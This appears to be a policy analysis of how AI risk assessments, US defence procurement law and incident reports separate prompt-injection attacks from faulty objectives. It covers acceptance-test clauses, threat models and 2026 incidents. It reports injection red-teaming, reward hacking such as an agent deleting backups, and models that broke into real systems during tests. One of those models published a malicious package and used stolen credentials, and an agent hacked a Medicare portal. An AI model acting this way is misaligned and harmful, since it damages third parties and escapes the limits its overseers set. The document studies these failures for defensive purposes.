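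A buyer who saw only the best row could easily become overconfident. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* relied on the browsing result. By the rule of three, no successful attacks in 129 environments is compatible with a weakness in up to 2.3% of similar environments, and an attacker would look for those. The result doesn't cover attacks that the red-teamers didn't think of. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security".

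Anthropic describes the stronger test as highly permissive because the attacker practised on the same 40 scenarios. Real attackers usually can't rehearse on their target, and repeated attempts may give them away. The 91% in the worst row therefore shouldn't be read as the share of planted tickets that would divert the company's agent.

Even the ranking of the models depends on the attacker. Against the older version of Shade, Opus 5 did better than Fable 5.1. Against the stronger version, Fable 5.1 did considerably better than Opus 5, although 56.87% of attempts on it succeeded. In that test, no attack worked on any of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Those requests were not a random sample, because the classifier determined which ones Fable 5.1 answered, and a new attacker might use other methods. The shortcut would therefore be misleading here, though it would give an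 upper bound of about 0.1%, as in the company's 3,000 clean tests.

Adding specification gaming to the score would hide even more. Opus 4.6 resisted every injection in the coding test and refrained from cheating on 55% of the impossible coding tasks, so a simple average would give it 77.5%. Another model could get the same average by scoring 77.5% on each test. That model would need protection from attackers as well as better objectives, whereas Opus 4.6 mainly needs better objectives.

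### One row in a risk register

Many organisations keep a risk register, a table in which each row lists a risk, its likelihood, its impact and the measures taken against it. Suppose the server company has a single row for "agent fails to install critical updates". It estimates a 4% chance each year that an attack will cause this and a 4% chance that a faulty objective will, so it enters 8% as the likelihood.

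The company then installs a filter that stops three quarters of attacks. The chance of an attack falls from 4% to 1%, the chance of a faulty objective stays at 4%, and the row should show 5%. But someone who sees only the combined figure of 8% might apply the reduction to all of it and enter 2%. A more effective filter would make the error larger. If it stopped every attack, the row would show zero when the true figure was 4%.

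Multiplying likelihood by impact hides the difference between scattered and simultaneous failures. If each failed agent costs $10,000, the average loss is $1,000 a month for both the 100 agents with independent faults and the 100 with a shared trigger. With independent faults, the company will almost never lose more than $20,000 in a month. With a shared trigger, it will usually lose nothing, but it has a one-in-a-thousand chance each month of losing $1 million. A company with $200,000 in reserve could cover a $20,000 loss but not a $1 million one, so the difference should matter to it a great deal.

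Separate rows in the register would fix the first problem. Fixing the second would also require recording which systems share an objective, a model or a source of instructions.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues separately that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, that severe misalignment unknown to the company is very unlikely to pervade its models, and that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. A reader who doubts the third claim, perhaps because she thinks the company underestimates insiders, can still accept the other two. The company's November card for Mythos 5.2, reviewed section by section in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), also treats prompt injection, reward hacking in training and impossible tasks separately.

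There seems to be no published case of a government risk assessment shown to be wrong because it merged attacks with faulty objectives. This is weak evidence that governments have avoided the mistake, because policy documents often give no figures to check. For example, Directive 3000.09 requires officials to minimise the probability of failures but does not set a number.

The nearest documented error is in the American centre's tests, where Hamin and Edelman found that the grader counted crashed servers as break-ins. That error came from specification gaming, not from merging the two problems. The harm from merging to government risk estimates is therefore an inference from the arithmetic and from how differently models perform on the two kinds of test. Documenting it would require an assessment that gave one figure for both problems, and enough later failures, sorted by cause, to compare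 with that figure.

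## What procurement requirements ask for

A supplier has little reason to run tests that no customer asks for, so the wording of a contract can matter more than that of a strategy. Congress told the US Department of Defense in some detail what to ask for when it buys AI, in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026. The act became law on 18 December 2025.

### Two sections on security

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the department 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to adopt a policy on the "cybersecurity and associated governance" of its AI. The policy must cover seven threats: serialization attacks (which hide malicious code in the file that stores a model), tampering, data leakage, prompt injection, model extraction, jailbreaks and supply chain attacks. Data leakage can happen by accident, as it did with the agent that revealed a medical appointment, but the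 other six require an attacker.

The policy must also include standards for testing, auditing and monitoring AI, but their stated purpose is to protect systems "against corruption and unauthorized manipulation". Tests designed for that purpose might not compare an agent's behaviour with its operators' wishes, so they could easily overlook the uptime agent, which nobody corrupted or manipulated.

The next section, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), matters more to suppliers because it affects their contracts. It requires the department to write a framework for the cyber and physical security of the AI it acquires. The department must then amend its contract rules, or take similar action, to require companies that develop, deploy, store or host this AI to follow the framework. The framework is meant to extend existing schemes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification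 (CMMC), which assesses the security of defence contractors that handle certain regulated data.

Section 1513 lists the topics that the framework must cover, including insider threats, counterfeit parts, data poisoning, adversarial tampering, theft and incident reporting. (Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) attributes counterfeit parts and data poisoning to Section 1512, but they appear only in Section 1513.)

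Neither section requires checking that a system's objective matches what its users want, though Section 1513 leaves some room for such a requirement. The framework's general purpose is to reduce risks to the department "from the use of such technologies", and an agent that leaves servers unpatched is such a risk. The list of topics isn't exhaustive, so the department could add specification gaming, which NIST already treats as a security matter in some cases.

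Another provision makes this less likely, because it requires the department to set security requirements in proportion to the danger of the technology "being stolen or tampered with". The uptime agent would rank low no matter how bad its objective is, since it would be of little use to thieves and nobody has tampered with it.

Section 1513 also defines the AI that contractors must protect to include software "used for evaluating the trustworthiness" of a system. A contractor must therefore protect its test software from thieves and saboteurs, but nothing in the section requires it to run the tests.

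These requirements may take years to reach contracts. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026), a law firm's note for contractors, points out that Section 1513 requires a status update to Congress by 16 June 2026 but sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. CMMC began with a provision in the act for fiscal year 2020, and the department finalised it only in autumn 2025.

### Rules that could cover the objective

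It would be unfair to criticise a security clause for covering only security if another clause covers the objective. Section 1533 of the same act gives some support to this argument. According to the Congressional Research Service, it sets up a team to write a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, with standards for performance, testing procedures, security requirements and compliance with the department's ethical principles. The section rightly lists performance and security separately.

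Section 6603, which concerns the intelligence agencies, is more explicit. It calls for testing standards that evaluate nine qualities, including efficacy, safety and "appropriateness". An agent that keeps servers running by leaving them open to intruders should fail on all three.

"Performance" is a less reliable term, because the uptime agent performs perfectly by its own score. The term's usefulness therefore depends largely on how the team under Section 1533 defines it.

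The law on testing weapons is clearer. It defines operational test and evaluation as a field test under realistic combat conditions to determine whether an item is effective and suitable for use in combat by typical military users. Engineers would call this validation. Hamilton's imaginary drone would probably fail such a test if the operator refused some strikes. But the definition covers items for use in combat, so it doesn't apply to an agent that maintains servers in an office building.

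In April 2025, the White House budget office issued two memoranda, one on using AI and one on buying it, that give civilian agencies rules closer to what the server company needs. For "high-impact" uses, mostly those that significantly affect people's rights or safety, agencies must state the system's intended purpose and test the system before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes. Such a test, done honestly, would very likely reveal a faulty objective. However, both memoranda exempt national security systems, and a civilian agency might not classify server maintenance as high-impact.

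An executive order of July 2025 went further into the design of models. It told agencies to require, in their contracts for language models, that the models be truthful and ideologically neutral. People disagree about that aim and how to measure it, but the order is strong evidence that a contract can include terms about what a developer trains a model to do.

In Britain, defence contracts can require a safety case under Defence Standard 00-056. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. A contractor couldn't write an honest one for Hamilton's drone without considering how the drone earns points. But the standard is mainly about physical harm, so it would do little about unpatched servers. The Ministry of Defence's principle on unintended harms in JSP 936 covers more, but suppliers don't have to prove anything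 under it until a project team turns it into contract terms.

The reply is therefore mostly right. Some rules could catch a faulty objective, and those for combat testing are strong, but they are less specific than the rules on attacks. The 2026 act names particular attacks and directs some of them towards contract rules and certification. A faulty objective is covered only by general words such as "performance" or "suitability", which each office interprets for itself. A supplier with limited time will probably work first on whatever it has to certify. This is an inference from incentives, and documenting it would require a case in which a supplier met the security rules but delivered a system with a bad objective that nobody had tested.

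### New models within 30 days

The House Armed Services Committee's May 2026 proposal would put new models on the department's shared platforms within 30 days of public release. It names only security tests, but it requires the fast-track process to meet all test and evaluation requirements that apply to the department's systems, so it wouldn't remove any existing check on objectives. It would also tie the process to the policy and framework required by the 2026 act, so the gaps in those would carry over.

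The 30-day aim is not a limit, so officials could take longer over a doubtful model. But they would have some reason to hurry, because the proposal requires the department's chief AI office to measure how long it takes to evaluate, authorise, deploy and update systems, and to report to Congress every year from 2027 to 2030 on progress towards the aim. A registry would track the models' performance and security status, but the annual report would only have to cover progress on speed. Speed would become a stated objective for the office, and people might meet it by dropping checks that no one has explicitly asked for.

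In fairness to the committee, the first 30 days are a poor time to test an objective. A general-purpose model arrives on a shared platform with no particular job, and an office later gives it one by writing an instruction such as "maximise uptime". The platform's security team can try prompt injections on the model straight away, but it can't test an instruction that nobody has written yet. It can still test the model's general tendency to cheat, for example with the impossible tasks that developers already use.

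The office that writes the instruction should test the objective, and test it again whenever the instruction changes. The proposal doesn't give anyone that duty, although the department's other testing rules might in some cases.

### The dispute over "supply chain risk"

A buyer can also make the opposite mistake of using a rule about sabotage against a supplier that has not sabotaged anything. Critics accuse the department of doing this to Anthropic in 2026.

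According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic's terms for the department always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic told the department that Claude wasn't reliable enough for such warfare and that the law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible.

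On 24 February, Defence Secretary Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he threatened to designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws.

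The laws sound alike, but the definition in Section 4713 of Title 41 doesn't mention an adversary, which is an important difference from Section 3252 of Title 10. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) both quote the Section 4713 definition. Section 3252 grew out of Congress's worry in 2010 about attacks on military networks through the global technology industry, while Section 4713 comes from a 2018 procurement security law.

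| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do to the system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Decision | Struck down, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

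#### What the department alleged

Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating with Anthropic, gave the department's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that the company's restrictive terms would give it an "operational veto", and that this met the definition in Section 3252. He also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, that Claude could "drift" and get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and that a black box controlled by a hostile company might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

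A backdoor planted on purpose is an attack. Drift is closer to distribution shift, and a hidden bias could come from poor data or a faulty objective. The contract terms restrict the customer rather than the model, so they are none of these. Michael put these four different problems into one legal category with one remedy, which was to exclude the supplier.

The claims about interference did not hold up well. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once the department has it, and that deployed models don't change on their own. The department and its cloud providers test each new model before anyone uses it in operations. By the summer, the government's lawyers had dropped the claim about real-time interference and argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version. They also conceded that Anthropic's technology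 was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which suggests that another supplier's model would be no easier to understand.

#### Two courts, two definitions

Judge Rita Lin struck down the designation under Section 3252. She held that the law was aimed at covert acts or hacks, not at openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had skipped required procedures. Her ruling leaves the department free to buy from someone else.

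The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the other law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", which requires no bad motive. It accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but held that the definition depends on what the company does, not why. Anthropic replied that it had no remote off switch. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and the department can't keep using an old one forever. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that neighbouring words in the definition, such as "sabotage", limit it to intentionally subversive and deceptive acts.

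The government has a serious argument that doesn't depend on sabotage. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, wrote that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical system. A commander could reasonably want to avoid that uncertainty even if she trusted the supplier's motives. But this is a reason to choose another supplier, which the department could do without calling anyone a security risk. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer suggested at the May hearing that the main issue was trust and warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

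CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, objects that the appeals court has turned a protection against malicious foreign espionage into a possible way to coerce contractors. CCIA's members sell to the government, so it has an interest in the outcome, but Judge Henderson made much the same point.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's objection that the ruling gives the secretary power over all contractors "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive". By 20 November the court had not decided, and the designation under Section 4713 was still in force. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree to rehear the case.

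#### Was a design choice treated as an attack?

The two restrictions that started the dispute were promises in a contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the department used Claude, so the same model would have behaved the same way under different terms.

A smaller episode in the case fits the description better, because a mismatch between a model's design and its user's needs became a minor part of an argument about an adversary. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic had designed that version's safeguards for the general public, and they were poorly suited to a health agency. Anthropic and its partners worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Judge Lin found nothing to suggest that the agency suspected malice or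 even negligence. The government's lawyers nevertheless cited the episode repeatedly in a case about possible sabotage.

Under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, a supplier that gave its model a bad objective by mistake might also be a supply chain risk, if training a model counts as manipulating it and motive is irrelevant. During the hearing, Judge Katsas said that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both remarks describe doubts about whether a model will do what its users intend, and those doubts apply to every large language model. Remarks at a hearing aren't part of a ruling, however.

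No court has decided such a case, so this remains conjecture. It would be a clear example of substitution, because the law's remedy is to exclude the supplier, but fixing the fault requires a better objective. Exclusion would make sense only if the supplier couldn't or wouldn't repair the model.

The dispute also shows that a system may not have a single intended goal. The designers and operators of the maintenance agent are assumed to want the same thing, but Anthropic and the department did not. An acceptance test cannot settle that kind of disagreement, so the contract has to specify whose goal counts before anyone can test for it.

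### Two acceptance clauses for the maintenance agent

Suppose the server company and its supplier agree that the administrators' goal counts, which is to install critical updates within seven days and otherwise keep downtime as low as possible. The company could then put two clauses in the contract. The first would require a test of resistance to attack.

> Testers with no authority over update policy shall make 300 attempts to change how the agent handles critical updates, by planting text in tickets, emails or logs. They may revise their methods as they learn. The buyer shall repeat each case without the planted text. The agent fails if, in more than three cases, it skips or delays an update that it installs when the planted text is absent.

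The second tests the objective.

> The agent shall maintain 20 spare servers, each with a critical update that requires a reboot. It shall have the same instructions as it will have in service, and the test shall include no planted text. The agent fails if any update is not active after seven days, as measured by software that the agent cannot alter. People who did not write the instructions shall also look for other ways the agent could score well while leaving the servers worse off, and shall test whether it uses them.

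The uptime agent passes the first clause because it skips the updates whether or not the planted text is present, so its matching runs never differ. It fails the second clause on all 20 servers. An agent with sound instructions that obeys any ticket fails the first clause but passes the second, because the second test contains no hostile tickets.

| Agent | Attack clause | Objective clause |
|---|---|---|
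| Told to maximise uptime, ignores planted text | Passes | Fails |
| Given sound instructions, obeys planted text | Fails | Passes |
| Given sound instructions, ignores planted text | Passes | Passes |
| Given sound instructions, misreads "staged" as installed | Passes | Fails if a spare server has the unfamiliar system |

The last row shows that failing the second clause doesn't prove the objective is wrong, so engineers would have to look at the agent's records. An agent that reports the update as installed has probably misread the screen, while one that decided against a reboot to protect its score has the wrong objective.

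#### Why not one clause?

A buyer who only wants patched servers might prefer a single clause requiring the agent to install every update despite planted text. That clause would be cheaper, but it could reject both bad agents only if the updates in the test require reboots. Security staff who write the test may concentrate on the hostile tickets and choose small updates that need no reboot. The uptime agent would then pass, because it would install those updates promptly and ignore the tickets.

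A supplier that failed the single clause also wouldn't know what to fix. It might spend months training the uptime agent to resist instructions in tickets, even though the agent would not have followed them anyway.

#### Setting the pass mark

The first clause allows three failures because a perfect record is too much to ask of current models. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that an agent passes is the chance of at most three successes in 300 attempts:

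P(pass) = Σ (k = 0 to 3) C(300, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(300 − k)

where C(300, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of 300. An agent with p = 0.3% passes about 99% of the time, one with p = 1% about 65% of the time, and one with p = 3% only about 2% of the time. If the clause allowed no failures at all, the agent with p = 1% would pass only 5% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, so these figures are a rough guide to the pass mark and not a promise about safety.

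The main part of the second clause needs no such calculation, because 20 servers are more than enough to expose the uptime agent. The search for other loopholes is harder to specify, because no number of tests can show that the testers have thought of every loophole. The contract could set how long they spend on it, say ten working days, and require them to write down what they tried.

#### Who pays for a failure

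The company can reasonably hold the supplier to the first clause, at least for the parts of the system the supplier provides. The second is harder to apply because the fault may be the company's own. If its operators wrote "maximise uptime", the supplier delivered an agent that followed its instructions, so the contract should make the company rewrite the instruction and pay for another test. If the agent still skips updates under a sound instruction, and its records show no misreading, the fault more likely lies in what the supplier's training rewarded, so the supplier should pay.

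Passing once isn't enough under either clause. The company should repeat both tests when the supplier replaces the model. After a new instruction, it should mainly repeat the second test, though the first is worth repeating if the instruction changes what the agent may read or whom it may obey.

A model may also detect that 20 idle servers are a test and behave better on them than it would in service. The company can reduce that problem by keeping the independent measuring software running after acceptance and comparing its results with the agent's own reports.

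## Threat models and incidents without an attacker

A supplier preparing for the attack clause would normally begin with a threat model. Security teams usually first list the assets, or things worth protecting, and then the people who might want to harm them. For each attacker, they write down his goals, access and knowledge of the system, and the methods these allow. They choose countermeasures last, because each one has to block a method.

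The planted ticket in version B fits this order easily. The uptime objective in version A leaves most of the entries empty.

| Entry | Version B: planted ticket | Version A: told to maximise uptime |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | Customers' data and working servers | The same |
| Attacker | Anyone who can file a ticket | Nobody |
| Aim | Keep known holes open for a later break-in | Empty |
| Access | The ticket form | Empty |
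| Knowledge | That an agent reads the tickets | Empty |
| Method | A line of text that reads like an order | Empty |
| Countermeasure | Stop tickets from changing update policy | No method to block |

The operators in version A were honest, and if every change of objective had needed a second signature, another honest operator would probably have signed "maximise uptime" too. An engineer who has to complete the form will still be tempted to fill the gaps with a malicious operator who sets a harmful objective on purpose, and to list a second signature as the countermeasure.

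Siva Kumar and colleagues use similar entries. For each attack, they record whether it compromises confidentiality, integrity or availability, and whether the attacker needs inside knowledge of the model or only needs to send it queries and observe the answers. They leave these fields out for unintentional failures, which is sensible, since the question of an attacker's knowledge doesn't apply to reward hacking. But an engineer who follows their advice and consults the threat model about reward hacking would have no attacker to describe in it.

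A faulty objective needs its own form, and four questions would cover most of it. What is the stated objective, word for word? What is the easiest way to score well on it? Which part of the intended goal would that damage? What would reveal the damage if the agent's own report looked perfect? The uptime agent's stated objective is "maximise uptime". The easiest way to score well is never to reboot, which would hold up security updates, and a separate scan for missing updates would reveal the problem. Answering the second question takes imagination, as does listing an attacker's methods.

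### The agent as an insider

When a threat model lacks an attacker, analysts often treat the AI agent itself as one, in line with the Future of Life Institute's "synthetic insider threat". They then ask what harm the agent could do with its access if it were trying to. AI control researchers make a similar assumption when they design safeguards meant to hold even if a model is working against its developer.

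If analysts treat the agent as the attacker, they can fill in the threat model's entries for access, knowledge and methods, because the agent can run commands, knows the network and can postpone any update. They don't have to decide whether it is hostile or mistaken, since limits on its actions and records it can't alter are useful either way. Treating the agent as an attacker is also the safer assumption when it might hide what it is doing.

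Analysts who picture the agent as an insider look for a hostile aim in it, but the uptime agent's aim came from the operators' instructions. Security staff do distinguish malicious insiders from careless ones, but the uptime agent is neither, because it carefully follows a bad instruction.

Dismissal, the usual remedy for an insider, also fails here. Dismissing a dishonest employee removes the cause, but a company that replaces the uptime agent with a rival supplier's and keeps the same instruction may well end up with the same unpatched servers.

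Analysts could therefore go through the agent's powers twice, asking first what it could do if it were hostile and then what it could do by pursuing exactly what the operators asked for. The second pass takes little extra work because the list of powers is the same.

### Two public catalogues

Many analysts start from ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American nonprofit MITRE. It arranges techniques by what an adversary is trying to achieve at each stage, such as gaining access or stealing data, so it has no place for a failure without an adversary. MITRE declares this scope, but a company that used ATLAS as its only checklist would miss the uptime objective.

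OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, covers more in its 2026 list of the top ten risks for agentic applications. The first entry, "agent goal hijack", describes an attacker who redirects an agent, as in version B. The last, "rogue agents", also covers agents that go wrong by themselves. In one of its examples, an agent that has to cut cloud costs reward hacks by deleting the backups, which is very close to version A.

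The recommended measures are less helpful than the example, because they are mostly logging, isolation, monitoring and shutdown. If a company shut down the cost-cutting agent, restored the backups and restarted the agent under the same instruction, it would soon delete the backups again.

### Break-ins during Anthropic's tests

Several incidents in 2026 tested these ideas on real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three in which Claude models broke into outside organisations during evaluations. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and a much longer analysis.

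All four tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine in a fictional setting and find a hidden piece of information, the flag. The same outside partner had built them. Three separate things went wrong:

- **The misconfiguration.** The exercises had a live internet connection, and neither Anthropic nor its partner knew.
- **The false briefing.** The prompts told the models that they had no internet access. They also set no limits on where to look for the flag.
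- **The models' conduct.** The models went on attacking despite evidence that the systems they had reached were real.

Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It recognised the company was real but attacked it anyway, assuming it was part of the exercise. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the target was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

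Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security firm, and the model used that firm's credentials to get further into its infrastructure. The firm would fit awkwardly in a threat model, because nobody had targeted it and Mythos 5 had not known that it existed.

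Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been properly isolated. But isolation can't solve the whole problem. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the model had internet access by design in that test, so there was no misconfiguration to fix.

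A better briefing would have helped with some models more than others. Anthropic reran parts of the tests with altered evidence, and Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when there were added clues that nobody had authorised it. Clearer signs that the internet was real made little difference to Mythos 5, which stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous.

The briefing was partly a specification failure. Anthropic wanted the models to capture the flag inside the exercise, but the prompts did not state that limit. The models' conduct is harder to classify. Anthropic calls it recklessness, combined with biased reasoning that favoured whatever let the model continue. One plausible conjecture is that training that rewards finished tasks taught the models to behave like this, which would be a faulty objective at an earlier stage. However, Anthropic found no single root cause,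 and biased reasoning did not become more common during the training runs it examined.

Anthropic changed its classification of the incidents between the two reports. In July it judged them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (The harness is the software around a model.) That judgement relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, which often called the internet a simulation. By September, after rerunning the tests and examining the models' internal states, Anthropic had concluded that the conduct was misaligned.

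The list of repairs changed with the label. In July, Anthropic mainly listed containment, monitoring and checks on outside partners, though it already planned more training on conduct like Mythos 5's. In September it added tests for the two faults and described renewed efforts to remove training tasks that reward misaligned behaviour. This is fairly good evidence that the label matters. It also shows that finding the correct label can take a lot of work, even for a company that has complete records and can repeat the event.

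The models' behavior is not fully fixed. In a simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these figures, partly because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

The insider analysis would have led the testers to check the network connection, and that check would have prevented all four cases. But Anthropic found no concealment and no goal beyond the assigned task, so a search for a hostile insider would have found nothing.

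### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent found a way to run commands on the Medicare server without an account or password, and retrieved public and non-public data.

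No one has reported that an outsider planted instructions or tampered with the agent. The known facts fit a specification failure, because the task was to collect information and the intended goal surely excluded breaking into a government server to get it. They don't show whether the prompt mentioned authorisation or whether training had rewarded this kind of persistence. If the prompt prohibited unauthorised access, the agent disobeyed a sound instruction, and the developers would have to examine its training.

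The damage seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that there were no "broader compromises" but the incident was "obviously unacceptable".

OpenAI and Albanese's office described the same event in several ways. OpenAI's first email to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, reported a "security vulnerability". Albanese's office wrote of "a rogue AI agent" that "had infiltrated government websites", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). OpenAI apologised for "a new kind of cyber incident" in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

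The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), which led the government's review, gave the most careful description of the incident. Its *Terms of Reference* separate the cause, "mis-aligned activity during an internet research task", from the effect, a cyber incident.

#### Nine days out of 92

The first label affected how people responded. OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and staff found it about 36 hours later in a daily sweep. They treated it like any report of a website flaw, and confirmed the flaw on the fifth day. The Prime Minister's office and the Australian AI Safety Institute heard of the incident only after nine days.

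PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* finds that the government's procedures were well designed for malicious cyber activity but "not designed to identify and respond to novel incidents of this kind". Officials were unsure how novel the incident was, so they did not consider its wider implications early.

This is one of the few documented drawbacks of handling an incident without an attacker through a process built for attackers, and it was a modest one. OpenAI accounts for the first 83 of the 92 days between the break-in and the ninth day after the email. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August but wrote to Services Australia only on 10 September. The review calls the disclosure's timing and method inadequate. The nine days in Canberra delayed policy decisions, but there is no sign that they led to further damage. Part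 of that delay was due to the choice of inbox, which would also have slowed a report of an ordinary attack.

#### One event, two repairs

The portal had a flaw that any intruder could have used, so Services Australia had to close it whatever OpenAI's agent was trying to do. An ordinary threat model works well for Services Australia, because the intruder comes from outside and sends an instruction through a public page. Only OpenAI, which has to stop its agents from doing the same thing elsewhere, has no attacker to list in its threat model.

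A smaller Australian case has the same structure. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC, 2026) responded to news reports about an AI assistant that booked gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The centre correctly called this goal misalignment.

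However, GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* reports that, for mitigations, the notice also referred organisations to guidance on defending against AI-enabled attacks. That is reasonable advice for the gym, because its server should enforce the booking rules against everyone. For the assistant's developer or user, following it would mean defending against attacks instead of fixing the objective, which left out the gym's rules and the other customers.

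| Case | Repair for the victim | Repair for the developer or operator |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 and the company with the same name | Strengthen passwords, close open endpoints | Isolate the test, state which systems are in scope, train the model to check authorisation |
| Mythos 5 and the PyPI package | Stop trusting unknown packages | Isolate the test, train against recklessness and biased reasoning |
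| OpenAI's agent and the Medicare portal | Close the flaw in the public interface | Restrict internal agents, limit how they may collect data |
| The gym assistant | Enforce booking rules on the server | Include the gym's rules in the objective |

The Australian government acted on both columns, though it could do more about the first. The review recommends reducing old technology and exposing fewer systems to the internet. For developers, it also recommends regulation that makes the incentives for safety as strong as the commercial incentives for speed. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, described new internal measures to a parliamentary committee.

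### Did the breach rules fit?

Australia's laws fitted the victim's side of the incident better than OpenAI's. The main offence of unauthorised access to data requires a person who intends the access and knows it is unauthorised. An AI agent is not a person, and OpenAI says the incident was unintentional. Australia's data breach scheme covers personal information, and OpenAI found no sign of any. The scheme also places its duties on the organisation that holds the data. So probably nobody had a clear legal duty to tell the public.

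The government has accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One is to consider mandatory reporting, within a time limit, of AI safety incidents, "including but not limited to misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". This wording is good because it makes the cause (misaligned behaviour) and the effect (a cyber incident) separate grounds for a report, so it could cover an agent that damages machinery or cheats customers without breaking into anything. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that laws planned for 2027 may include such a duty.

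Bot Mutiny also reports that the government is looking at options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Some countries use offences of this type against corporate bribery. Prosecutors can charge a company for not preventing a wrong, without proving that its managers intended it. Such an offence would close the gap over intent, but its effect on the objectives companies give their agents would depend on what counts as reasonable prevention. If courts looked only at isolation and monitoring, a company could give its agents careless objectives and still have an excellent defence.

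### Section 1501: sorting by level of response

Section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, as drafted in May 2026, would give the US Department of Defense its own reporting rules under a single department-wide programme for AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

The section defines an incident by what happens. An incident occurs when an AI system causes unintended operational, safety or security harm, operates outside approved limits, or materially degrades a mission. Near misses also count if they could have caused significant harm. Both versions of the maintenance agent qualify, so someone can report the missing updates without knowing which version happened, which is right for a first report.

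The definition of a vulnerability is less clear. It covers an "exploitable weakness, vulnerability, or systemic issue" that could, among other things, create a safety risk or lead to unintended behaviour. A faulty objective is arguably a systemic issue, but "exploitable" may apply to all three nouns or only to "weakness". If it applies to all three, a reviewer who noticed the instruction "maximise uptime" before the agent started work might have nothing to report, because the instruction could cause harm without anyone exploiting it.

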